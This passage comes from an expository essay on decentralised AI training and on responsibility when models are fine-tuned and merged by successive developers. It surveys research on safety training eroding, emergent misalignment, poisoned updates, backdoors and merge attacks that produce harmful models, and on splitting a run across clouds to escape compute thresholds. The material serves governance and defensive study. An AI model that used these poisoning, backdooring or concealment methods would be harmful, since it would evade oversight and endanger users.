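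Staff also prepared the text, slowed the planned decline in the learning rate when participation was lower than expected, and changed α when progress stalled. They then trained a chat version on nearly 15 billion more tokens, without the people who had lent their chips for the main run. Developers usually teach a model to give warnings and refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

The two designs differ most in who can stop a run or publish the weights. Covenant AI published its model under the Apache licence, but every participant had a full copy after each round and could have published it first. If Covenant AI had shut down the validator and withdrawn the text, a determined group could have replaced both and continued. Pluralis could have stopped its run by turning off the first and last stages, leaving the contributors with fragments of the model. Pluralis had machines in every stage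 and saved checkpoints from them, so it could have assembled the full weights, although its report describes a design in which no single party ever has them.

Pluralis's researchers want to go further and make the weights impossible to extract, so that the model's value stays with the people who trained it. They speak of "collectively trained, collectively owned models". In the invented case, this would have stopped B from fine-tuning a private copy. It would also stop outside researchers from examining the model on their own machines, and the owners would still need a way to decide when to withdraw it.

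By Thompson's two tests, the organisers of these runs are much more responsible than the contributors, because they knew what data the model was learning from and could change it. Someone whose computer processed one stage for a weekend contributed little to the result and was hardly negligent in not knowing more. EU guidance also usually places responsibility on the coordinator when a consortium makes a model. Contributors who take a share of ownership or income are harder to treat as bystanders, and American partnership law may become relevant to them.

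### A very small example

CrowdGPT is a 2026 project to train a language model on contributors' own computers. *Crowd-v1*, the card for its first model, gives the size as about 657 million weights in one place and 502 million in another. The weights in the published file are random, so the model cannot yet write a sentence. Contributors can use a checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that they all have the same starting file.

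The card does not specify who will choose the training text, accept updates or test the result. It lists only one author, an account called Vxtzq. The model will belong to the community only in the sense that the MIT licence allows anyone to use, change or sell it, so a contributor will have no more say over it than a stranger who downloads it. If the model turns out to be harmful, the contributors will presumably have to ask Vxtzq to take it down.

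None of this matters much for a tiny model with random weights. But writing down who holds these powers would have been easy before training began, and it will be harder once several hundred people feel that the model is theirs.

### Could anyone detect or stop a run?

Kryś and colleagues have two main worries, the first of which is that developers could conceal large training runs. Some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The EU, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that each saw only a modest job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a calculation by analysts at the research organisation RAND that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM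 by splitting it into 58 smaller jobs. Cloud companies might notice the traffic between the parts, but only if they shared information with one another. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide a run could lengthen or disguise the intervals.

The other worry is that a dangerous model could be hard to stop. Even when its weights are published, few people can run a powerful model at scale, because that takes expensive chips, most of them in data centres that a government can find. If a network of peers could both train and run the model, a government would have no obvious place to intervene.

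These worries concern different people. A community training run that needs strangers to join can hardly be kept secret. Pluralis showed its progress on a public website, and Covenant AI coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. A single developer who rents chips from many companies could more realistically hide a run, but once caught, that developer is one identifiable party. A network that nobody can shut down would be a harder problem, but no one has yet built one that trains large models.

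Others were less alarmed. Lynette Bye argued in 2025 that decentralised training was not yet a policy nightmare, and Seferis and Fist argued that authorities could probably detect a divided training run. Kryś and colleagues also concede that the new methods change where the chips can be but do not reduce the number a developer needs, and that the largest companies can adopt any improvement volunteers discover. They expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall, and suggest judging it by how much it adds to existing risks.

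The runs since then support the argument from scale. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, a twentieth of the EU's figure. Avraham and colleagues report about 3 × 10²² for theirs. In September 2026 Marin, the open laboratory that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. Counting only the active weights, that run needs roughly five times as much computation as Covenant-72B took. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing from The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. An open project that wants a large model still seems to do better with one rich donor than with a crowd, and regulators can easily find the donor.

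The need for coordination also limits how far control can be spread. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) simulated a different method and saw quality fall sharply below roughly 60%. Somebody has to exclude slow and unreliable machines, or write the program that does, which tends to bring back a coordinator.

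Neither limit is necessarily permanent. Avraham and colleagues calculate that internet connections become less of an obstacle as models grow. If a developer doubles the width of the model's layers, the data passing between stages double but the computation within each stage quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

The argument from scale is also weaker if a crowd improves an existing model instead of training one from nothing. Developers improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, and they may generate a thousand attempts for each change to the weights. Contributors can produce the attempts on separate computers and send in only the text and the scores. Kryś and colleagues note that a single high-end Apple desktop can run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. A group could start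 with a strong model like this, which a company has already paid to train. Prime Intellect tried this approach with INTELLECT-2, which seems to have performed worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralised training was the reason. If a crowd produces a dangerous model in the next few years, it seems more likely to do so this way than by training one from nothing, as was done with Covenant-72B.

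### Privacy makes a harmful contribution hard to trace

An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. An attacker who sees a hospital's update may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update.

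Suppose three contributors want to change one weight by +2, +3 and −8. Each pair first agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds to their change and the other subtracts. If the first and second share 40, the first and third share 15, and the second and third share 60, then the first sends 2 + 40 + 15 = 57, the second sends 3 − 40 + 60 = 23, and the third sends −8 − 15 − 60 = −83. The coordinator adds these up and gets −3, which is the correct total because the secret numbers cancel out. But the coordinator cannot tell that the third contributor wanted a large change in the opposite direction from the other two.

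Usually the third contributor just has unusual data. But researchers have repeatedly found that a participant can poison a model by sending data or updates designed to make it misbehave. A coordinator who can see individual updates may notice that one is far larger than the others or makes the model worse. Covenant AI's validator depended on access to individual updates, and the run also scaled down unusually large ones so that no participant could dominate the average. With secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot directly inspect any single update. Adding random noise to the updates instead protects individual records but tends to make the model less accurate.

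Tracing a model's behavior to one participant is difficult even when nothing is secret. Training combines the updates over thousands of rounds, and each participant trains on a model that the others have already changed. To learn exactly what one participant's updates did, an investigator would need all the updates and would have to repeat the run without that participant's. Nobody would do that for a model like Covenant-72B over an ordinary injury claim.

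Good records would at least narrow the search. Pluralis authenticated each machine and recorded when it was active and in which stage. Covenant AI's participants put their updates in storage that the others could read. But accounts on the blockchain can change owners, so Lidin and colleagues can give only a minimum number of participants. An investigator might identify the account that sent a bad update without knowing who was using it at the time.

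One compromise is for the coordinator to add up the updates in small groups, so that a bad result can be traced to a few contributors instead of hundreds, but the smaller the group, the more the sum reveals about each member. Contributors could also keep sealed copies of their updates for a later investigator, though a malicious contributor probably wouldn't keep theirs. Ansari, writing about monitoring computer chips, concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, and the same seems true here.

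Suppose A, the collective in the invented case, had trained its base model on tradespeople's private messages using secure aggregation, and one contributor's messages recommended mixing drain cleaners. Tests on A's original model might show that the fault was there before B or C did anything to it, but A would have no way to find out whose messages had caused it. A can't fairly use this as an excuse, because it chose a method that hid the contributors from it. A could still have tested the finished model for dangerous advice, which does not require knowing who contributed what.

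## How much risk does each step of derivation add?

Testing A's finished base model would show what A passed on, but not how B and C changed it. Applying Thompson's two tests to each step in a derivation chain means checking whether the step made the model more dangerous and whether the modifier could have expected that. Researchers have run experiments relevant to both questions.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

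Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that later developers can unintentionally weaken a chat model's safety training, which teaches it to give warnings and refuse dangerous requests. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Both models gave more harmful answers after this training, though the increase was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples. Qi and colleagues imagined someone fine-tuning a safe model into a chatbot for high-school students without noticing that this had weakened the safety training they were relying on. They thought this could lead to legal liability.

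Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on very little data can make a model comply with harmful requests. Their models initially complied with almost none of the harmful requests tested. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a model complied with 85.7% of those requests in the worst case. A model trained on science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar fine-tuning, so a developer who checks only whether a model is still useful could easily miss that it has become less safe.

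Guo and colleagues used randomly chosen training examples to cause a collapse in refusals comparable to the one earlier researchers had blamed on a few unusual examples, so B could not have prevented it just by reading through the data. The model's signal to refuse seemed to survive, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers. A few safety examples brought the refusals back. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations for the fragility, including that safety training acts mainly on the first words of an answer and on a small part of the weights.

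The average effect of fine-tuning on safety may be small. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) tested 235 versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, fine-tuned with lightweight methods that leave the original weights fixed and train a small number of extra ones. The share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Google's Gemma was the only model with a significant decline. Alibaba's Qwen improved slightly, and Mistral's model varied most. Answers about fraud and privacy became less safe, while answers about malware became safer.

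These results conflict less than they appear to, because one is a worst case and the other is an average. Guo and colleagues also found that a lightweight method protected safety training when the dataset was small, but less so with more data. Taraghi and colleagues used more than 20,000 examples per model, so the method cannot explain the whole difference.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests another reason for the variation. Safeguards lasted longer when the upstream developer's safety examples were less similar to the downstream developer's data. If so, the damage depends on how similar the two datasets are, and each developer may know only one of them.

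Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models tuned for step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers to about 54–58% of test prompts, compared with 6–22% for small models tuned to follow instructions. But these models differ in more than their last round of tuning, so the gap doesn't show what the tuning did.

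B could therefore have known that fine-tuning might remove the warnings, but not that it would. By Thompson's standard, that weakens the excuse of ignorance, but how much depends on whether we expect a hobbyist to follow this research.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

B's examples were not quite harmless, because they taught the model to leave out caveats, which could predictably lead it to give fewer warnings. In other cases, fine-tuning has had effects that nobody would guess from the data.

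*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many models with other kinds of bad data, such as incorrect advice.

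To compare models, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

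A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before and 60% afterwards would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always misbehaves.

Averaged over the datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Size made no clear difference. Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same questions. These scored near zero, so the bad answers caused the shift, not fine-tuning alone. Harmless fine-tuning looks less risky here than in Guo and colleagues' results, perhaps because the controls learned from well-behaved answers to the same questions that the other models learned to answer badly.

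The extreme scores call for some caution. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence, and Qwen3.8's design may have limited what fine-tuning could change. The researchers ran each combination only once. Still, the same bad dataset can apparently damage one base model badly and another only a little, so the outcome depends on A's model as well as B's data.

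A short test can miss the damage. The usual eight-question test for emergent misalignment gave the insecure-code models an average score of zero, but the larger test found a clear increase in discrimination. If B had asked a few questions about household chemicals, B would probably have noticed a missing warning about them, but not a change in an area B hadn't thought to check.

Inspecting the data more closely would not tell B much either. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, an EleutherAI study, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. They estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment, then retrained the model with a fifth of the examples removed. The rate fell to about 40% without the most influential fifth, rose to almost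 55% without the least influential fifth, and barely changed without a random fifth. The most influential examples differed from one model to another, so B could not have identified them without studying how A's model reacted.

Upstream developers might eventually be able to warn others where their models are fragile. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which also reproduced emergent misalignment, found that both the effect and its reversal were highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The quick recovery that others had reported largely disappeared once the study controlled for answer length. For now, a hobbyist can foresee that training on bad answers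 is risky, but can hardly foresee how far the effects will spread.

### Merging

If C simply averaged its two parent models, each weight of the merged model would be:

θ = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the first parent's share. A model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so a half-and-half merge won't necessarily behave half like each parent.

Sometimes merging does no visible harm. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes merging five specialised models in all ten possible pairs, at each of two sizes of Llama 2. The merged models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. However, all the parents came from safety-trained models, and the merged models inherited weaknesses from their shared base model. C knew much less about its parents' safety training.

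Merging can also weaken safeguards. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen, each with its own base model, in different proportions. Scores on a toxicity test got worse as the base model's share grew, then settled at about the base model's level. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The researchers argue that such a merge adds no new risk to the community, because anyone can already download the base model. This reasonably answers fears about people looking for a dangerous model, but it doesn't help C's customer, who wasn't looking for one and would have been safer with the original instruction-tuned model.

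A merge can also spread a fault from one parent, a problem Hasan Hammoud and colleagues summed up in the title of their 2024 study, "One bad model spoils the bunch". *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which reviews earlier work, cites findings that merging can pass on misalignment and backdoors, which are hidden faults that a particular input triggers. Of the other studies it reviews, some found that merging diluted backdoors, and others found that faults appeared only after the merge. According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), an attacker can prepare models that each pass as safe but that, once merged, give harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time.

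Some researchers use merging to restore a fine-tuned model's safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a method that selectively merges the model with a safety-trained one, though the result may keep biases and unsafe behaviour from either. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing merged models in several ways because their safety may depend on the task.

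Merging can therefore leave safety unchanged, reduce it or improve it, and tests of the parents don't reliably show which. C was the only one of the three who had the merged model before the sale. C would have needed to test it even if both parents had come with excellent test results.

### What the upstream developer can do in advance

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that upstream developers are unlikely to be able to predict or deal with the risks of every modification, while downstream developers may know too little about the original model to recognise the risks they have added. Upstream developers would therefore like to build in safeguards that still work after others modify the model.

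The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tried to stop models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, whereas most safeguards teach a finished model not to use it. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

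The filter flagged each document that contained at least two words from a list, and a small language model then judged whether to remove it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the language model and removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

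When the researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material, the models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't undo the filtering either, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard that the researchers had added after the main training. This second result matters more to a collective that expects most of its modifiers to be well-meaning.

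The protection failed when the researchers supplied the information along with the question, as a search tool might. The rival safeguard helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, so they expect good training data to be harder to obtain.

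Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the published models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other kinds of tampering might succeed where theirs had failed. Filtering still kept the knowledge out of the model as released, but A could not promise that it would stay out.

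In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering, using medicine as a harmless test subject. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work better at larger sizes. But 2.1 million tokens is roughly 15 novels, which would hardly stop a determined person. The figure is not directly comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because *DETER* measured how well models predicted text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well they answered questions.

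Filtering would not have helped A with the drain cleaner, because an assistant has to know which cleaning products react dangerously before it can warn people about them. A's model had that knowledge but lacked a lasting tendency to use it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In earlier studies they discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

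To change a model's tendencies, a developer might add training text instead of removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding examples of well-behaved AI to the last part of base training made models misbehave less but lowered their average performance on other tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. A developer would also want to know whether the improvement survives a hobbyist's fine-tuning.

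It is fair to expect more of A than of B or C on dangerous knowledge, because only the base model's developer can choose what goes into it at the start. A has less influence over warnings and refusals once others start modifying the model, but it could still publish its safety questions with the weights and state that modifiers need to run them again. This would take very little effort and make it harder for B and C to plead ignorance.

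### Measuring each stage's contribution

When a modified model does harm, an investigator may want to know which stage of its development was responsible. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose to measure this by asking how the final model would have behaved if a stage had never happened:

effect of a stage = behaviour of the actual model − behaviour of the model without that stage

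Retraining without the stage is usually too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues use records of the original training to estimate what it would show. For each training step, they take the change it made to the weights and estimate how later steps magnified or shrank that change. They multiply the result by how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight, then add up the values for all the steps in the stage.

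They checked the estimates by retraining small and medium-sized models. For a model that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and real effects averaged about 0.95. For one that classified photographs of celebrities, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. They also examined a toxic-comment detector that had learned to react to words for race, gender and religion. Retraining it without the three stages that the method estimated had contributed most to this made it rely on those words less.

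This is good evidence that the method can point to the right stage, at least in models of this size. Zhang and colleagues say it remains an open question whether it will work for large models. The possible error also grows exponentially with the number of later training steps, so the earliest stages (A's, in the invented case) are the hardest to measure. The method needs detailed training logs, which a hobbyist like B probably didn't keep, and it doesn't cover C's merge, which involved no training steps.

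For A, B and C there is a simpler way, provided that all the model files survive. An investigator could ask each version the customer's question 100 times and count the answers that lack a warning. The investigator could also make the merge again with A's original in place of B's version. Suppose these were the results:

| Version | Answers without a warning, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A's original model | 2 |
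| B's fine-tuned version | 40 |
| A's original merged with C's other parent | 4 |
| C's product | 70 |

Without B's fine-tuning, the product would have failed 4 times instead of 70, so B's step accounts for 66 failures. Without the merge, C would have been selling B's version, which failed 40 times, so the merge accounts for 30. These add up to 96, more than the actual 70, because each step made the other worse. A court could not simply turn these numbers into percentages of the damages.

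Conversely, if B's version failed 70 times on its own, and the merge failed 70 times even without B's fine-tuning, removing either step would change nothing. Both steps would score zero, and B and C could each say that the accident would have happened anyway. Thompson's test of cause avoids this by excluding the other sufficient act.

Even a perfect measurement of cause would not establish fault. Without A's training there would be no model, so A is a cause of everything the product does. Whether A was at fault depends on how its actions compare with what a careful collective would have done. The same goes for B, who could have kept the caveats in a few hundred of the examples. C's worst mistake was to sell the product without asking it any questions about mixing chemicals. That omission changed no weights, so measuring the training stages would not reveal it.

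Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their method as a tool for auditing and diagnosis. The customer's lawyer could at least use the simpler comparison to decide whether to look for B. That comparison requires proof of which files went into the merge and a copy of the other parent model, which C downloaded from someone it has never met.

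## Can a model's ancestry be established?

An investigator who wants to compare A's, B's and C's models first has to show that C's product came from B's version, and B's from A's. Most public evidence of this is what developers chose to write on a model's page, and they often wrote nothing. Comparing the models themselves can fill some of the gaps.

### Trees and merges

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes a family of fine-tuned models as a tree. The base model is the root, and an arrow runs from each model to every model fine-tuned directly from it. Every model except the root has exactly one parent, so only one path leads back to the root.

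In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped such families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants, and the family spanned five generations. Thirteen of the original model's 18 children were quantisations, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own.

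A merged model has two or more parents, each of which may also be a merge, so the number of ancestors can double with every generation. Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other kinds of derivative and left them out of their analysis of family resemblance, so that analysis doesn't cover C's product, which is a merge. Averaging works only if the parent models arrange their weights in the same way, and people usually merge models that share a base. C's other parent therefore probably descends from A's model too. If it does, proving that C's product descends from A's model would not prove that B's version was involved.

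### What the hosting platform knows

Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to its autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). More than 170,000 of the models derive from Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (the pages that hold a model, dataset or application), so for some models, there may be nobody who remembers what went into them.

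Few people use most of these models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the company's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A missing record does little harm if nobody uses the model, but B's version could have few downloads and still end up in a product, because C needed to download it only once.

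Hugging Face automatically records which account uploaded a model, when, and how often it has been downloaded. The uploader supplies the rest, including the base model, the type of derivation, the licence, the training datasets and the model card. *modelDNA* (2026) notes that the base-model field is optional and unverified, and cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but Hugging Face thought the gaps serious enough to ask volunteers to fill them in by hand.

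Even a truthful entry may name only the model's immediate parent. Unsloth is a community account that republishes models in compressed or ready-to-tune form, and Constellation Research quotes the summer report as ranking it the third-largest source of derivatives. Someone who fine-tunes one of Unsloth's copies may name that copy as the parent, and an investigator then needs Unsloth's page to trace the model to its original developer, such as Alibaba or Google.

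Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models, with a median length of about 238 words. Nearly all the models with known relatives had one, but this is partly circular, because uploaders on Hugging Face declare a model's parent in a header at the top of its card. A parent's card averaged about twice the length of its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". So documentation tends to get thinner as more people modify a model.

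Wrongly declared parents are harder to count, because someone has to compare the models' weights. *modelDNA* gives the example of Reflection-70B, which its promoters marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. Other developers then compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up.

### How licence terms disappear

Licence labels can mislead readers about a model's ancestry, although they should be more reliable than model cards because many licences require people to pass the terms on. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 recorded links, mostly with looser terms for the child. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the licence. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence,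 it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement.

More licence terms disappear when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced about 7,000 popular models into some 136,000 software projects. They checked that each project's code ran the model rather than just mentioning it, then compared the licences. In 35.5% of cases, the programmers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. They kept non-commercial licences 6.7% of the time, and licences written specifically for AI, such as RAIL licences, 0.4% of the time.

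Some of these cases may not be breaches. A project's licence covers its own code, and a program that fetches a model from Hugging Face when it starts arguably does not redistribute the model. Jewitt and colleagues say their method does not give a definitive legal reading. They also found that a compatible licence was available for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, which suggests that most programmers were careless rather than unable to comply.

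*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes a related problem it calls licence laundering. In 91,067 of 232,270 chains (39%), the licence of something upstream was unknown, but the person downstream stated a definite one. The paper also cites a finding that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, so most people who reuse a model cannot check what its licence should have been. It advises rights holders to use contracts or restrict who can download the model rather than rely on labels.

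A restrictive licence from A would therefore probably not have reached C's customers, and an investigator can't infer much from a licence. If B's version carried the same licence as A's, that would be weak evidence of descent, and a different licence would hardly count against descent.

### A statistical test of descent

Suppose B left the base-model field empty and C does not say where its product came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only sending prompts to the suspect model and reading the replies. It relies on parent and child models often continuing a text in the same way, because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little.

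The tester starts by choosing random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue it with "be". The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and several control models, which do similar work but certainly aren't ancestors. For each of these other models, the tester then counts how often its first token matches the suspect's:

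μ = number of matching first tokens / number of prompts

Even unrelated models match fairly often, so μ means little by itself. It has to be higher for the suspected parent than for every control. Suppose a tester sent 1,000 prompts to C's product, A's original and three controls, with these invented results:

| Model compared with C's product | Matches out of 1,000 | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
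|---|---|---|
| A's original | 450 | – |
| Control 1 | 400 | 0.012 |
| Control 2 | 350 | about 0.0000025 |
| Control 3 | 310 | less than 0.000000001 |

To get the last column, the tester divides the gap between the two match rates by the amount that sampling alone would typically produce. If μ is the match rate for A's original, μ₁ the rate for Control 1, m their average and T the number of prompts, then:

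z = (μ − μ₁) / √(2m(1 − m) / T) = 0.05 / 0.0221 ≈ 2.26

If A's original matched C's product no more often than Control 1 did, a z of 2.26 or more would occur about 1.2% of the time. Running several comparisons makes a misleading result more likely by chance, so the tester tightens the thresholds. With three controls, the smallest probability must be no more than 0.05/3, the next no more than 0.05/2 and the largest no more than 0.05. All three probabilities meet their thresholds, so the tester would conclude that C's product descends from A's model.

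The 1.2% means that luck in the choice of prompts is an unlikely explanation for the resemblance. It is not the probability that the models are unrelated, because two models may also resemble each other if their developers trained them on much the same text. Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. Using more prompts revealed more of the true relationships but also more of these accidental resemblances, so a larger share of the parents it named were wrong. When the tester had a particular parent in mind from the start, the test almost never confirmed a false one.

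The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, picked at random, the share of accusations that were correct fell to 55% in one set of models and below 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. Two medical models may look like parent and child if the controls are all general chatbots. C's lawyer would ask how the tester had chosen the controls.

The test works less well on models that someone has retrained heavily or deliberately disguised, and the researchers did not try it against developers who knew how it worked. It also suits C's merge poorly, because from several candidates it identifies at most one parent, the one most similar to the suspect model, and C's model has two. To show that C used B's version rather than another fine-tune of A's model, the tester would need those other fine-tunes as controls. But Nikolić and colleagues warn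 that controls descended from the same base raise the level of agreement expected even without a direct relationship, and can hide a real one.

A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), is designed to recognise a model through an online service even if the seller has changed its settings, so it would suit C's product. The tester needs the suspected ancestor's exact probabilities for each next token, which anyone can compute from A's published weights. But *Stemma* assumes that the seller has not altered the model or the service to evade the test. It tests only whether two models are related, so the investigator would need upload dates or other evidence to show which came first.

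### When the weights are available

B's file is public, and a court might order C to hand over its own. An investigator who has the weights can do much more. Horwitz and colleagues found properties of the weights that indicate whether two models are directly related and which is the parent, and used them to rebuild whole family trees. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also rebuilds trees, but it assumes that every model has one parent and that none is missing from the collection. C's merge breaks the first assumption, and the second also fails if the other parent has disappeared from the site.

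*modelDNA* includes a method for estimating which models were merged and in what proportions. It samples weights from the same positions in each model and finds the mixture of candidate parents that comes closest to the merged model. Suppose that at three positions one candidate has the weights 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, the other has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the merged model has 0.3, 0.4 and 0. A mixture of 75% of the first and 25% of the second gives exactly these numbers. With two real models and thousands of positions, such a match would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The researchers checked their estimates against merges whose recipes were public.

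The method depends on having the right candidate parents. If the investigator has B's version but not the other parent, the best available mixture may fit badly or give B's version too large a share. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as a worse failure than a missed relationship, which seems right for a tool that might lead someone to sue a hobbyist.

### Signatures, ingredient lists and audit trails

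This detective work would be less necessary if developers kept better evidence from the start, for example by signing the model file. The publisher computes a checksum of the file and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

A signature shows who published a file, but not whether the file is safe. A's signature would be just as valid on a model that told people to mix drain cleaners. The signature also doesn't carry over to descendants, because any fine-tuning changes the checksum. B could sign the new version along with a statement that it came from the file with A's checksum, but this would prove only that B had made the statement. Unless someone has confirmed whose key it is, B's signature would link B's uploads to one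 another without revealing B's name.

An AI bill of materials lists a model's ingredients, such as its parent models, datasets and software, ideally with versions, licences and checksums. It is most useful after someone finds a fault. If B announced that the fine-tuning had removed safety warnings, every company with a proper list could check whether it had used B's version. But the maker writes the list, so it shows only what the maker declared, which may be incomplete. Few uploaders fill in the dataset field on Hugging Face, so many of these lists will probably have blanks too.

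An audit trail records events in order, including decisions. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a company log the exact base model and its source, the version of the fine-tuning data, the tests and their known limits, who approved the release and any exceptions they allowed. In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would also show what instructions and settings the model had at the time. A bill of materials would not usually include these.

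The log should also be tamper-evident. A common technique is to include in each entry a checksum of the previous one, so that changing an old entry causes a mismatch. This helps reveal later changes, but doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written or that nothing was left out. If C had logged "safety tests passed" after asking the model only harmless questions, the entry would be misleading, but the checksums would still match.

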